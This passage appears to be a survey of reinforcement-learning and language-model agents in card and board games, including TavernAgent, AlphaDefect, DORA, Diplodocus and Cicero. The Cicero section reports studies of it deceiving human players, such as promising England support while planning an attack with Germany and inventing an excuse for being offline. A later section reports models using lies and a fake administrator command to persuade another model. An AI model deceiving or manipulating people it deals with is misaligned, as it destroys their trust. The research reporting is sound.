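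Ma and Wang also argue that the agent plays as well as the server's best players. In its last 20 leaderboard records, its average placement was 1.60, compared with 2.34 for the ten highest-rated players. These placements are estimated from rating changes, and 20 records is a small sample. In the researchers' own logs, the agent's last five versions averaged 2.54 over 56 games and came first in 30% of them. The results firmly support a place among the top 100, but it is less certain that the agent matches the top ten.

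### Better builders than players

Language models did most of the work of creating TavernAgent. In a system called AutoTavern, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had separate roles, such as programming the rules, training the player, modelling opponents and checking results. They shared a record of their findings, including past mistakes. A person set goals and settled unclear rules, sending 418 messages in all.

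In 20 days, the agents wrote a simulator of about 63,000 lines, ran about 10,000 experiments and produced 23 versions of the player. The simulator runs 190 to 280 complete games a second on one processor core. Live games exposed faults that led to 184 fixes. Of these, only 35 concerned the game's rules, while 73 corrected differences between how the simulator and the live game represented the same situation in the network's input.

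In a game with chance, search can appear to work better than it does if it has access to future random outcomes. The agents tested a search that copied the current game and played it forward, and it seemed to raise the share of first places by 23.6 percentage points. But by mistake, the copies included the state of the random-number generator, so the search used the actual future contents of the tavern and the actual results of fights. The gain disappeared when each copy received new random numbers.

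Good simulator results could also be misleading. The tenth version came first nearly twice as often as the ninth in tests, but its ladder rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 over 32 games. Technical failures affected 18 of those games. The agents also found that it played weakly in the early and middle turns, which had not shown up in the tests.

Ma and Wang then gave language models the same kinds of decisions TavernAgent makes. Each model received a text description of the situation and the relevant card rules. The table shows the three models that had helped build the system.

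| Player | Correct on play tasks | Correct on rule tasks | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TavernAgent | 91% | Not tested | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 95% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 92% | 6.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46% | 56% | 2.0 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest play score of the 11 models tested. It could usually predict what a card would do but was much worse at choosing the best play. The model would also be too slow for live games, where a late turn lasts about two minutes and can require around a hundred actions.

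Much of the gap comes from calculation. For fights and short-term decisions, TavernAgent simulated 256 fights for each option, while the language models had to estimate the outcomes from text. When GPT-6 Astra could use the simulator too, its score on 144 short-term decisions rose from 62% to 97%, close to TavernAgent's 99%. The language models also answered with little or no reasoning, so these results don't show the best they could do with more time.

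Questions about longer-term plans are a better test of learned judgement because TavernAgent answered them from its policy alone. It chose the best plan 75% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-6 Astra. However, the correct answers came from games played out by an earlier version of TavernAgent, so they may favour plans that suit its style.

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) found a similar gap in Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with 186 possible actions. A player who draws the Exploding Kitten without a Defuse card loses. The trained agents beat two open-weight language models, Qwen3-30B by 8.5 to 1 and Gemma-4-31B by 6.5 to 1, although both sides had the same information. Both models are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and Qwen3-30B won only half of its games against a player making random moves.

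The trained agents and the language models differed most clearly in how they used the Attack card. A player who already owes two turns can play it to make the opponent take four. The trained agents had learned the value of this move from thousands of games and used it in 31.9% of their attacks. The language models had only a description of the rule in their instructions, and Gemma used the move in just 3.7% of its attacks and Qwen in 0.6%.

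Ananda Kumar also compared mixtures of training opponents. One group of agents had to play more games against fixed opponents, such as a rule-based program, and fewer against their own past versions. The language models won 7% of their games against this group, compared with 15% against a group trained without that requirement. But in a tournament of 20 trained agents, the first group finished 18th on average, while the comparison group averaged 14th. Little of the training was repeated, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result suggests that calibrated opponents could help TavernAgent against people while leaving it weaker against other trained agents. Ma and Wang report no attempt to train an agent to exploit TavernAgent.

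### Magic is still at an early stage

Magic: The Gathering has more than 27,000 cards, and players can often respond during each other's turns. *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 56 of those cards and five fixed decks, so agents don't have to build their own. The agent receives 3,077 numbers describing what it can see and chooses among 478 actions, of which usually 2 to 15 are legal. A turn takes 10 to 20 decisions.

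An agent trained with PPO won 68% of its games with a fast, aggressive deck but only 21% with each of two slower decks, one built around stopping the opponent's plans and the other around building up mana in the early turns. Simple hand-written scripts did about as well as the agent with some decks. The agent probably did worse with the slower decks because the benefits of their early moves come much later, though da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained each agent only twice and suggest that longer training might help.

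In another experiment, the agent received separate estimates for factors such as life totals and the strength of each side's creatures, to help it work out which moves had led to a win. This raised the win rate with two decks and lowered it with the other three.

Training on the full game of Magic would require a much larger simulator. Bertram reported in 2025 that no fast one existed, which is why that drafting study compared draft picks with those of human players instead of testing the decks in games. AutoTavern suggests that language models could help write such a simulator, but Magic has nearly 28 times as many cards as Battlegrounds has game objects.

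## Slay the Spire 2: building a deck with no opponent to learn from

Slay the Spire 2 is a single-player card game in which an agent has to plan over hundreds of decisions but never has to outwit an opponent. Mega Crit released an early version in March 2026. The player takes one character through a series of fights, adding cards to a weak starting deck, and wins only by surviving the last fight. The strongest published agent is AlphaDefect (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, *AlphaDefect*, December 2026).

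A run covers about 50 floors in three acts, each ending with a boss. The player picks a route on a branching map through fights, shops, rest sites and random events. In a fight, the player draws cards each turn and spends limited energy to play them, and the game shows what each enemy will do next. After most fights, the player may add one of several cards to the deck. Health, cards, potions and relics (items with permanent effects) carry over from floor to floor. At Ascension 10, the highest difficulty, the last act ends with two bosses in a row.

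A run with the Defect, one of the six characters, takes about 800 decisions, about 85% of them in combat. The player knows which cards are in the draw pile but not their order. Future encounters, rewards and some enemy moves are also hidden.

The main long-range trade-off is in building the deck. Chen and colleagues give the example that taking more cards helps the player survive early on but often makes the whole run harder to win. The final bosses have so much health that the player needs a deck whose damage keeps growing during a fight, and such a deck is often very different from one that does well early. Extra cards also make the player less likely to draw any particular card. If a player draws five cards a turn, a given card is in the first hand half the time with a 10-card deck, but a sixth of the time with a 30-card deck.

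The result of one run is weak evidence about any of these choices. Fifteen saved versions of the Defect's network, all with about the same win rate, played the same 1,000 seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random events). On 783 of the seeds, some versions won and others lost. The decisive moments are also rare in the training data. Chen and Xie (2026) found in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* that the last act's boss accounted for 7% of one agent's decisions but 59% of its losses, even at the lowest difficulty.

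### What replaces self-play

In self-play, an untrained agent faces an equally weak opponent, so it wins about half its games from the start. Slay the Spire 2 doesn't get easier for a weak player, and an untrained agent loses nearly every run.

The lack of an opponent also removes several problems. The game doesn't adapt, so training can't go in circles as it did in the two-card bluffing game. Predictable play is safe because no opponent can exploit it, and AlphaDefect takes its most probable move. The order of the draw pile depends on a shuffle, not on anyone's policy, so a program can sample it without a belief model.

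AlphaDefect trains with PPO on the game's own code, run without graphics. Each character has a single network that makes every decision, with separate outputs for combat and for run-level choices such as cards and routes. Chen and colleagues use shaped rewards, which credit progress as well as winning. The agent gets 0.02 for each floor, usually 0.1 and 0.5 for the first two bosses, 1.5 for the first of the final pair and 4 for winning. An agent that dies at the last boss therefore gets about 3 in total, compared with about 7 for a win.

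For most characters, half of the game processes play full runs and the other half play practice fights. The program saves the player's deck, health and items at each map choice, then replays a later fight from that point with new random events. It picks practice positions for the final two bosses with a probability proportional to

[p(1 − p)]³

where p is the estimated chance of winning. A position with a 50% chance comes up about 21 times as often as one with a 90% chance, so the agent mostly practises fights that could go either way.

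Chen and Xie also restart training from saved points, but choose them based on where full runs end in defeat. For the Regent character, this raised the win rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points over choosing evenly among the same kinds of situation. For the Silent, the effect was small and inconsistent. They explain that the stage with the most losses isn't always the one where improvement raises the win rate most. Suppose a player must pass two stages, with chances of 60% and 50%. In 100 runs, the player would lose 40 at the first stage and 30 at the second. But raising the chance of passing the first by one point adds 0.5 points to the overall win rate, while raising the second by the same amount adds 0.6.

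### Credit on two timescales

AlphaDefect estimates each decision's advantage with GAE, as Ataraxos does. With λ set to 0.95, each later change in the estimated value counts 5% less than the one before, which makes deck-building harder to learn. If the player takes a card, chooses the next room and then makes 60 decisions in a fight, a change in estimated value at the end of that fight counts only about 4% as much towards judging the card as a change right after taking it.

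AlphaDefect therefore judges run-level choices on a separate chain that skips the combat decisions:

δ_k = R_k + V_(k+1) − V_k

A_k = δ_k + 0.95 · A_(k+1)

Here k numbers the run-level choices, V is the estimated value at each choice, A is the estimated advantage, and R_k is the total reward between choice k and the next. The reward for the fight now counts in full toward the choice of room and at 95% toward the choice of card. Combat decisions keep the ordinary chain, which for most characters stops soon after each fight.

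Even the run-level chain doesn't span a whole run, because the program cuts each run into segments of at least 64 decisions so that it can train on fresh data. At each cut, it uses the value estimate in place of the rest of the run, so an early card choice gets credit for effects many fights later only through the value network. Chen and colleagues never tested the two timescales in isolation because they stopped the one comparison they started.

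### Showing the value network what the player can't see

During training, AlphaDefect's value outputs use information that its policy never receives, including the real order of the draw pile and the upcoming encounters. AlphaStar's value network similarly received both players' observations.

The extra inputs can remove luck from the training signal. Suppose a fight depends only on whether a key card is drawn in time, and the chance of that is 50%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a value network without the card order as input predicts 0.5. Training then treats every win as better play than expected and every loss as worse. A network given the card order correctly predicts 1 or 0, so training doesn't reward or penalize the policy for the shuffle.

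The same inputs can bias learning. In the red-or-black game from the explanation of determinization, the player could give up 0.1 to look at the card before naming its colour. A value network that receives the colour as input, but not whether the player has looked, gives the same value before and after the look. Looking then seems to lose 0.1 and gain nothing, and its benefit appears only later, with less weight. AlphaDefect's value outputs also receive everything the player can currently see, which should reduce such errors, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the bias.

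Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) gave the hidden information to the policy itself when they trained Suphx, a mahjong program from Microsoft Research Asia. They first trained it to imitate strong human players, then used self-play to train a version that could see the other players' tiles and the tiles still to come. They randomly hid these tiles from it, more and more often, until it could see none of them, then continued training at a tenth of the learning rate. Training an ordinary agent to copy the all-seeing one had worked poorly, because the ordinary agent couldn't reproduce choices that depended on tiles it couldn't see.

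Suphx also had to learn how each round affected the final result. A mahjong game has about 8 to 12 rounds, and only the final ranking counts, so a player far ahead may sensibly let someone else win a round. Li and colleagues trained a network on human games to predict the game's final reward at the end of each round, and rewarded the agent by the change in that prediction. Over 5,760 games in the expert room of Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong site, Suphx had a long-run rank of 8.74 dan, compared with 7.46 for a group of top human players and about 6.6 for earlier programs.

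To train PerfectDou, a dou dizhu program, Yang, Liu and colleagues gave the value network every player's hand and the policy only the visible cards, an approach AlphaDefect later used. They also based rewards on the fewest plays each player would need to get rid of all their cards, which they computed from the hidden hands. Suppose the landlord needs five plays and the peasants need three and seven, so the landlord is two plays behind the faster peasant. If the landlord makes a play that nobody can beat, the gap shrinks to one, and the landlord earns a reward while each peasant loses half as much. This encourages the peasants to cooperate, since only the faster one counts. Such rewards aren't essential, though, as Fan and Farina overtook PerfectDou with about 40% as much training while rewarding only the final result.

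### Search helps a little

AlphaDefect can also search during the hardest fights, when its network gives its favourite move a probability below 90%. For the Defect, Regent and Silent, the search covers the two final bosses and works as follows:

1. It takes up to four promising moves and samples new orders for the draw pile and new random events.
2. It tries the moves in the same sampled futures, with the network playing 12 more decisions after each.
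3. It compares the value estimates at the end and changes the network's choice only if another move is better by more than two standard errors.

For the Fool, Ironclad and Necrobinder, AlphaDefect uses an information-set tree with 32 simulations in all fights against bosses and "elites" (unusually strong enemies). In both searches the network receives only the information a player would have, which avoids strategy fusion.

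For the Fool, raising the number of simulations to 128 or 256 didn't help. On a set of final-act positions, even a search that could see the real future won only 2.8 points more than a fair search that couldn't. Chen and colleagues conclude that inaccurate value estimates are probably what limits the search.

AlphaZero's central step, training the network on the search's choices, also failed here. Chen and colleagues tried it four times, and the network never kept the gain. But it has worked in the original Slay the Spire, which shows that AlphaZero's loop doesn't require an opponent. *Amber Eye*, by the developer 8e9f, describes an AlphaZero-style program that learned from 13.8 million games in about a month on a desktop computer. It won 90 of 100 runs with the Ironclad at the highest difficulty, without access to the game's random seed. The program examines about 262,000 positions a move,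 and this much larger search could plausibly explain the different outcome, though the games also differ.

### Win rates at the highest difficulty

The table gives AlphaDefect's results at Ascension 10. The last column shows the win rate in runs that people uploaded to Spire Codex, a community site, for the same characters and difficulty. The Defect, Regent and Silent results are for game version v0.111.0, and the others are for v0.113.1.

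| Character | Training decisions | Without search | With search | Uploaded human runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 6.7 billion | 76.7% | 80.3% | 14.8% |
| Regent | 2.1 billion | 74.1% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Silent | 1.3 billion | 71.3% | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Fool | 1.3 billion | 62.2% | 68.0% | 13.4% |
| Ironclad | 1.4 billion | 67.9% | 73.1% | 10.9% |
| Necrobinder | 1.4 billion | 63.1% | 67.6% | 11.5% |

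The Defect needed the most training partly because the researchers developed the method on it. The test results also held up in the released game, where AlphaDefect won 645 of 866 livestreamed runs, almost exactly the 642.5 they predicted.

The human figures come from players of every skill level who chose to upload their runs, so they are not an expert baseline. Top players reportedly win at least 80% of runs at this difficulty. Of the players who uploaded at least 20 runs with a given character on v0.111.0, between 0.9% and 5.1% won that often, depending on the character. AlphaDefect is far better than a typical player and close to the best, but these data don't show that it has passed them.

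Between 47% and 68% of AlphaDefect's losses without search came in the last two fights. To test whether poor decks caused these losses, Chen and colleagues took the 241 Defect runs lost there and replayed both fights with new random events. AlphaDefect won 41% of them without search. A solver that knew all the random events in advance won 79%, so most of the decks could win with that knowledge. A real player can't have it, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap better play could close. Five attempts to improve the Defect's deck-building brought no gain, and forcing it towards particular types of deck lowered its win rate by 6 to 12 points.

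Without an opponent to punish narrow play, the agent can also settle on one style. The Silent's network almost stopped using Shivs, a group of cards that many people build decks around. A version that started its practice from positions in human runs used them more often, but its win rate of 72.7% was not significantly higher than the original network's.

### What the network needs to know

Chen and colleagues tested parts of the system by continuing the Ironclad's training in four copies, from 0.60 to 0.74 billion decisions.

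| Version | Runs won | Runs reaching the last act |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.3% | 85% |
| No identities for cards, relics, enemies and other content | 0% | 31% |
| No computed consequences | 49.0% | 82% |
| No practice fights | 58.1% | 86% |

The first change removed the learned embeddings and attributes that distinguish individual cards and enemies, and the network won none of its 1,000 test runs. The computed consequences are facts that the game's code can calculate from visible information, such as how much damage a card will do after all modifiers. Removing them caused a drop of 8.3 points, mostly through losses in the last act. In both cases the network had already learned to rely on the missing inputs, so a network trained without them from the start might do better. Practice fights made no measurable difference this late in training, but they could have helped earlier.

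### Earlier agents and language models

The other published results at Ascension 10 are for an earlier version of the game, v0.107.1. The programs Spire Mentor and AlphaSpire combine learned networks with tree search.

| Agent on v0.107.1 | Win rate at Ascension 10 |
|---|---|
| Best language models, using a computer | Up to 35% |
| Spire Mentor, its developer's figures | 14.0% |
| Spire Mentor, run by Chen and Xie | 8.8% |
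| Chen and Xie's networks, without search | 8.1% |
| AlphaSpire's networks, without search | 0.55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, through a text interface | 0 of 11 runs |

Chen and Xie also used PPO on the game's own code, with about as much training per character as most of AlphaDefect's networks had. AlphaDefect's networks are about three times as large and receive the computed consequences, but no experiment shows how much of the gap these differences explain. The change of version could also matter, because win rates are very sensitive to difficulty. Chen and Xie's networks won 80.2% of runs at Ascension 0, 51.8% at Ascension 8 and 22.8% at Ascension 9.

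The language-model results depend heavily on the setup. The 35% win rate comes from a test by Epoch AI, a research group, in which models played from screenshots and could consult the game's wiki. A player who wins 35% of runs would lose 11 in a row less than 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's 11 losses with the text interface. But GPT-6 Astra also lost all eight Defect runs that Chen and Xie tried in a setting similar to Epoch AI's.

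*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best language models win over 90% of runs in the original game at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026) describes a separate study at the highest difficulty, in which language models struggled in the second half of the run because they had played too safely.

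## Diplomacy: several players who can cooperate

A Diplomacy player has six opponents and rarely wins without help from some of them. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, and self-play can learn a policy that works only among copies of itself.

A small game shows both problems. Three players each choose left or right at the same time. If one player chooses differently from the other two, that player pays each of them one coin. If all three match, nobody pays.

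Choosing each side half the time is an equilibrium, because left and right both average zero when the other two play this way, so no player can gain by changing alone. But if two players agree always to choose left, the third, still mixing evenly, is the odd one out half the time and loses one coin a round on average, and the two who agreed gain.

The game has other equilibria, including everyone always choosing left and everyone always choosing right. If all three players start by choosing left 60% of the time, left earns 0.16 coins a round and right loses 0.24, so self-play drifts towards always left. If they start at 40% left, it drifts towards always right. Either way, the agents average zero against their own copies, and nothing looks wrong. But if an agent plays with two people who choose right 90% of the time, it loses 1.44 coins a round if it learned left and gains 0.16 if it learned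 right. More self-play won't help the agent that learned left, because left is the best choice among its copies.

### Visible pieces, hidden intentions

Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each of the seven players starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and a player wins by controlling 18 centres. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's.

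Support is the main reason to cooperate, and it has to match the other player's order exactly. England's fleet in Norway can support a German fleet moving into Sweden, but if Germany sends the fleet elsewhere, the support has no effect.

Many games end in a draw. Researchers usually score these by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the players' squares. Players with 16, 12 and 6 centres would get 59%, 33% and 8%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

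Every unit is visible, so the main hidden information is what the other six players intend to do. Unlike a hidden card, an intention can change while players talk. In the full game, players talk privately in pairs before each turn, and nothing they promise is binding. In the version without talk, called "no-press" or "gunboat", they can signal only through their orders.

### DORA: strong alone, weak in company

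Researchers have built Diplomacy programs since the 1980s, but most followed hand-written rules, according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a network to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. The self-play version did better among similar agents but worse among agents that imitated people.

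*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. DORA learns much as AlphaZero does, but in Diplomacy everyone moves at once, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn. A network therefore proposes a short list of sets for each player, and regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among these candidates, looking one turn ahead. DORA also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units to find good moves that the network missed.

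In a two-player version with only France and Austria, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after adjusting for luck. The players could practise against DORA as much as they liked beforehand. But an agent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of games.

The seven-player results were very different. In the table, SearchBot is an earlier program that combined human games with a one-turn search. The "human-started agent" began with networks trained on human games and kept using those networks to choose its candidate moves during self-play.

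| One player | Six opponents | The one player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did poorly among copies of the other. Weak play by DORA can't be the only explanation, because SearchBot should then have done well against six copies of it. Even agents from two training runs of DORA, which differed only in their random starting points, did not play well together. This is the same pattern as in the left-or-right game, and it suggests that the runs had settled on different conventions, such as which ally attacks and which supports.

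### Staying close to human play

One remedy is to keep the agent's policy near human play while it looks for better moves. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL, in which each player maximizes

u(π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

where u is the expected reward, π is the player's policy, τ is a network trained to imitate people, and λ sets how much the distance between the two policies matters. During the search, each player's next policy tends towards

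π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the average value of move a against the moves the others have tried so far.

Suppose people choose move A 10% of the time and move B 90%, but A is worth 0.02 more on a scale from 0 to 1. The search chooses A about 12% of the time with λ = 0.1, 45% with λ = 0.01, and almost 100% with λ = 0.001. With a large λ, the search therefore predicts what people will do. With a small λ, it plays better but still prefers human moves when the alternatives are about as good.

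Unlike the random magnet in Ataraxos, the human policy steers the agent towards conventions that people follow.

In tests by Jacob and colleagues, search with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, search scored about 5% higher than it did with no penalty, and also predicted human orders better. DORA's top-ranked order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time.

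### Diplodocus

Diplodocus, an agent from Meta, adds self-play to this method. It is the subject of Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. It chooses its orders as follows:

1. A network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. In each round of the search, every player draws a λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and chooses orders from the policy that this λ gives.
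3. A value network evaluates the positions one turn ahead, which updates the average value of each choice.
4. After the last round, Diplodocus plays from its own policy for λ = 0.0001.

The different values of λ represent both people who mostly follow habit and people who calculate more. Diplodocus uses the lowest value for itself to find the best reply to the others, who don't know how it plays. On the first turn it uses higher values, which makes its openings more varied and more human. During self-play training, a similar search chooses the moves and the networks learn from the results, while the imitation policy τ stays fixed.

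Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-High was trained with larger values of λ than Diplodocus-Low. Another program, BRBot, learned the best response to the imitation policy. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. The ranks are among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

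| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best human players or even BRBot. The gap to BRBot was clearer in a separate test among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. BRBot is probably weaker because it learned to exploit blunders that the imitation policy makes more often than people do.

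Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one expert called "exceptional" and another "very weak." They criticized DORA for starting conflicts with too many neighbours and failing to expect retaliation.

Diplodocus did more than copy people. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus, as Italy, entered one of Austria's home centres early. Players often treat that as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in a very strong position.

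### Cicero: from planned moves to messages

In the full game, an agent also has to talk to the other players. Self-play alone would be a poor way to learn this, because agents that train only with each other have no reason to use English. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combines a language model with planning like that of Diplodocus. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained the language model on 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

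The link between planning and talking is the "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. The researchers used another network to label every message in the training games with the moves that it implied. They trained this network only on situations where the players seemed to be telling the truth about their orders. The language model could then learn which words go with which plans. During play, Cicero works like this:

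1. It predicts each player's orders from the board and their conversation. An imitation network gives a first guess, and piKL adjusts it towards moves that would benefit that player.
2. It chooses its own best orders against those predictions.
3. For each message, it combines these orders with the likely reply that would help Cicero most, and gives both to the language model as the intent.
4. Filters reject messages that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.
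5. It recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest plan when time runs out.

This lets Cicero respond to promises without simply believing them. In one test position, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own forces. When England sent a hostile reply, Cicero attacked. When England agreed only if Cicero gave up its positions in Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies on the coast.

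Experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages to be consistent with Cicero's plan when the language model was given an intent, compared with 83% when it was given the board but no intent.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The players weren't told that an AI was in their game, and none of their in-game messages suggested that they had noticed.

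### How much did the talking help?

These results don't separate Cicero's negotiation from its tactics. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, they let three copies talk and kept the other four silent. The best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres, which was within the margin of error. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. This is good evidence that Cicero gains little from talking to copies of itself, but talking to people could matter more.

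Cicero also played 24 games in which two to four of the seats were held by people and it held the rest. It won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players were equally good. It averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

People were better negotiators than Cicero. When one person suggested a move that another person had not planned, the suggestion succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% when Cicero suggested one to a person. People in this study knew they were playing against an AI and became fairly good at identifying it, which may have made them less willing to listen to it. The gap may therefore not come entirely from what Cicero wrote.

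### Did Cicero deceive people?

Meta's paper described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this with examples from Cicero's games. As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the same waters. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another game, after a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, Cicero claimed to have been on the phone with a girlfriend.

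Cicero's design makes some broken promises likely even without a plan to deceive. It recalculates its orders after each message, so it can break a promise soon after making it honestly. Its promises about later turns also depend on a model that imitates people, who sometimes lie. But Park and colleagues point out that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea example, because Cicero made the plan with Germany before it made the promise.

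Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to compare promised moves with actual orders, and found broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. The comparison is rough because about half of the cases the program flagged were errors, and it missed false promises of alliance. Yet people suspected lies in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's. Cicero probably broke specific promises less often than people did, but it still deceived some of them despite Meta's efforts to make it honest.

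### General language models at the table

Cicero needed a large collection of human games. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, instead gave general language models with no special training a text description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open-weight model. Larger models generally did better, with OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 on top, but between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

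How the models played depended heavily on their instructions. Mistral-Small, another small model, originally told 58.9% of its units to hold, which usually wastes a turn. More aggressive instructions cut this to 24.1%. With the same aggressive instructions, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. A poor result may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model's ability to plan.

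Talking did not always help the stronger player. Without talk, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with talk the gap was only 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to attack them. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these tactics and shifted opinions more than twice as far. A person would probably have ignored it, so success at persuading Mistral-Small is weak evidence of skill at negotiating with people.

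Training on the game can also help. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for the version without talk. The model averaged 23.0% against a group of programs that included Cicero, although none of them used search in that test.

Newer studies focus more on language models' behavior than on their skill. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes private diary entries in which models describe using truces and non-aggression deals to manage their rivals. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in ancient China. Games among copies can show how alliances form but, as DORA showed, not how well an agent would cooperate with players that aren't copies of it.

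## Catan, Dominion and Terra Mystica: economies on the table

Players of Catan, Dominion and Terra Mystica spend most of the game building an economy, and they win by turning it into points. They seldom attack one another, and apart from trades in Catan they have little to negotiate. Nearly every turn, they face the hard decision of whether to buy something that earns more later or something that scores now.

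AlphaZero's method has reached the level of top human players in one game of this kind, 7 Wonders Duel. Results in the other games are much weaker, but researchers have put far less work into them, in one case training a Dominion program for only 45 minutes.

### When an investment pays

Suppose a player can buy points for 2 coins each. A card called the Mill costs 4 coins and produces 1 coin on each later turn. With n turns left after this one, the Mill produces n coins, worth n/2 points. Spending the 4 coins on points now gives 2 points, so the Mill is the better purchase only when n is greater than 4.

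The player usually doesn't know n, because a rival may be able to end the game. Catan ends when someone reaches ten points, and some of those points can be on hidden cards. Suppose a rival with one hidden card will end the game after three more turns if the card is good, and after six if it isn't. If the longer game has probability p, the expected number of turns is 3 + 3p, and the Mill is worthwhile when p is above 1/3. To estimate p, the player must consider how the rival would have played with each card, which is the same problem as judging a bet in the two-card bluffing game.

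A second card, the Guild, costs 2 coins and makes a Mill produce one extra coin a turn. The table shows how many points each purchase gains or loses compared with immediately spending the same coins on points.

| Turns left | Mill only | Guild only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +3 |

With the Guild available, the player no longer needs to estimate p, because buying both cards breaks even after three turns and gains 3 points after six. But a rival who sees both cards on the table has more reason to hurry. If the rival can finish in two turns, buying both cards loses the player a point.

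The row for four turns matters most for a learning program. Neither card adds any points alone, but together they add one, so an agent that tries them one at a time will learn to treat both as useless.

### 7 Wonders Duel: an economy in full view

*Learning to Play 7 Wonders Duel Without Human Supervision* (Paolini, Moreschini and colleagues, 2024) applies AlphaZero's training loop to a game with an economy and chance but no private information. Two players take turns picking cards from a layout that is partly face down. The cards provide resources, coins, military strength, science symbols or points. A player can win on points, by military conquest, or by collecting six different science symbols.

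The program, ZeusAI, differs from AlphaZero mainly in how it handles chance. When a move turns over face-down cards, the search keeps at most 11 possible results in training, enough to cover every result when a single card turns over. In matches it gradually allows more. The network is a transformer, the design behind language models, and it treats each card as an item with a location. It doesn't receive the cards' costs or effects, so it has to learn them from play.

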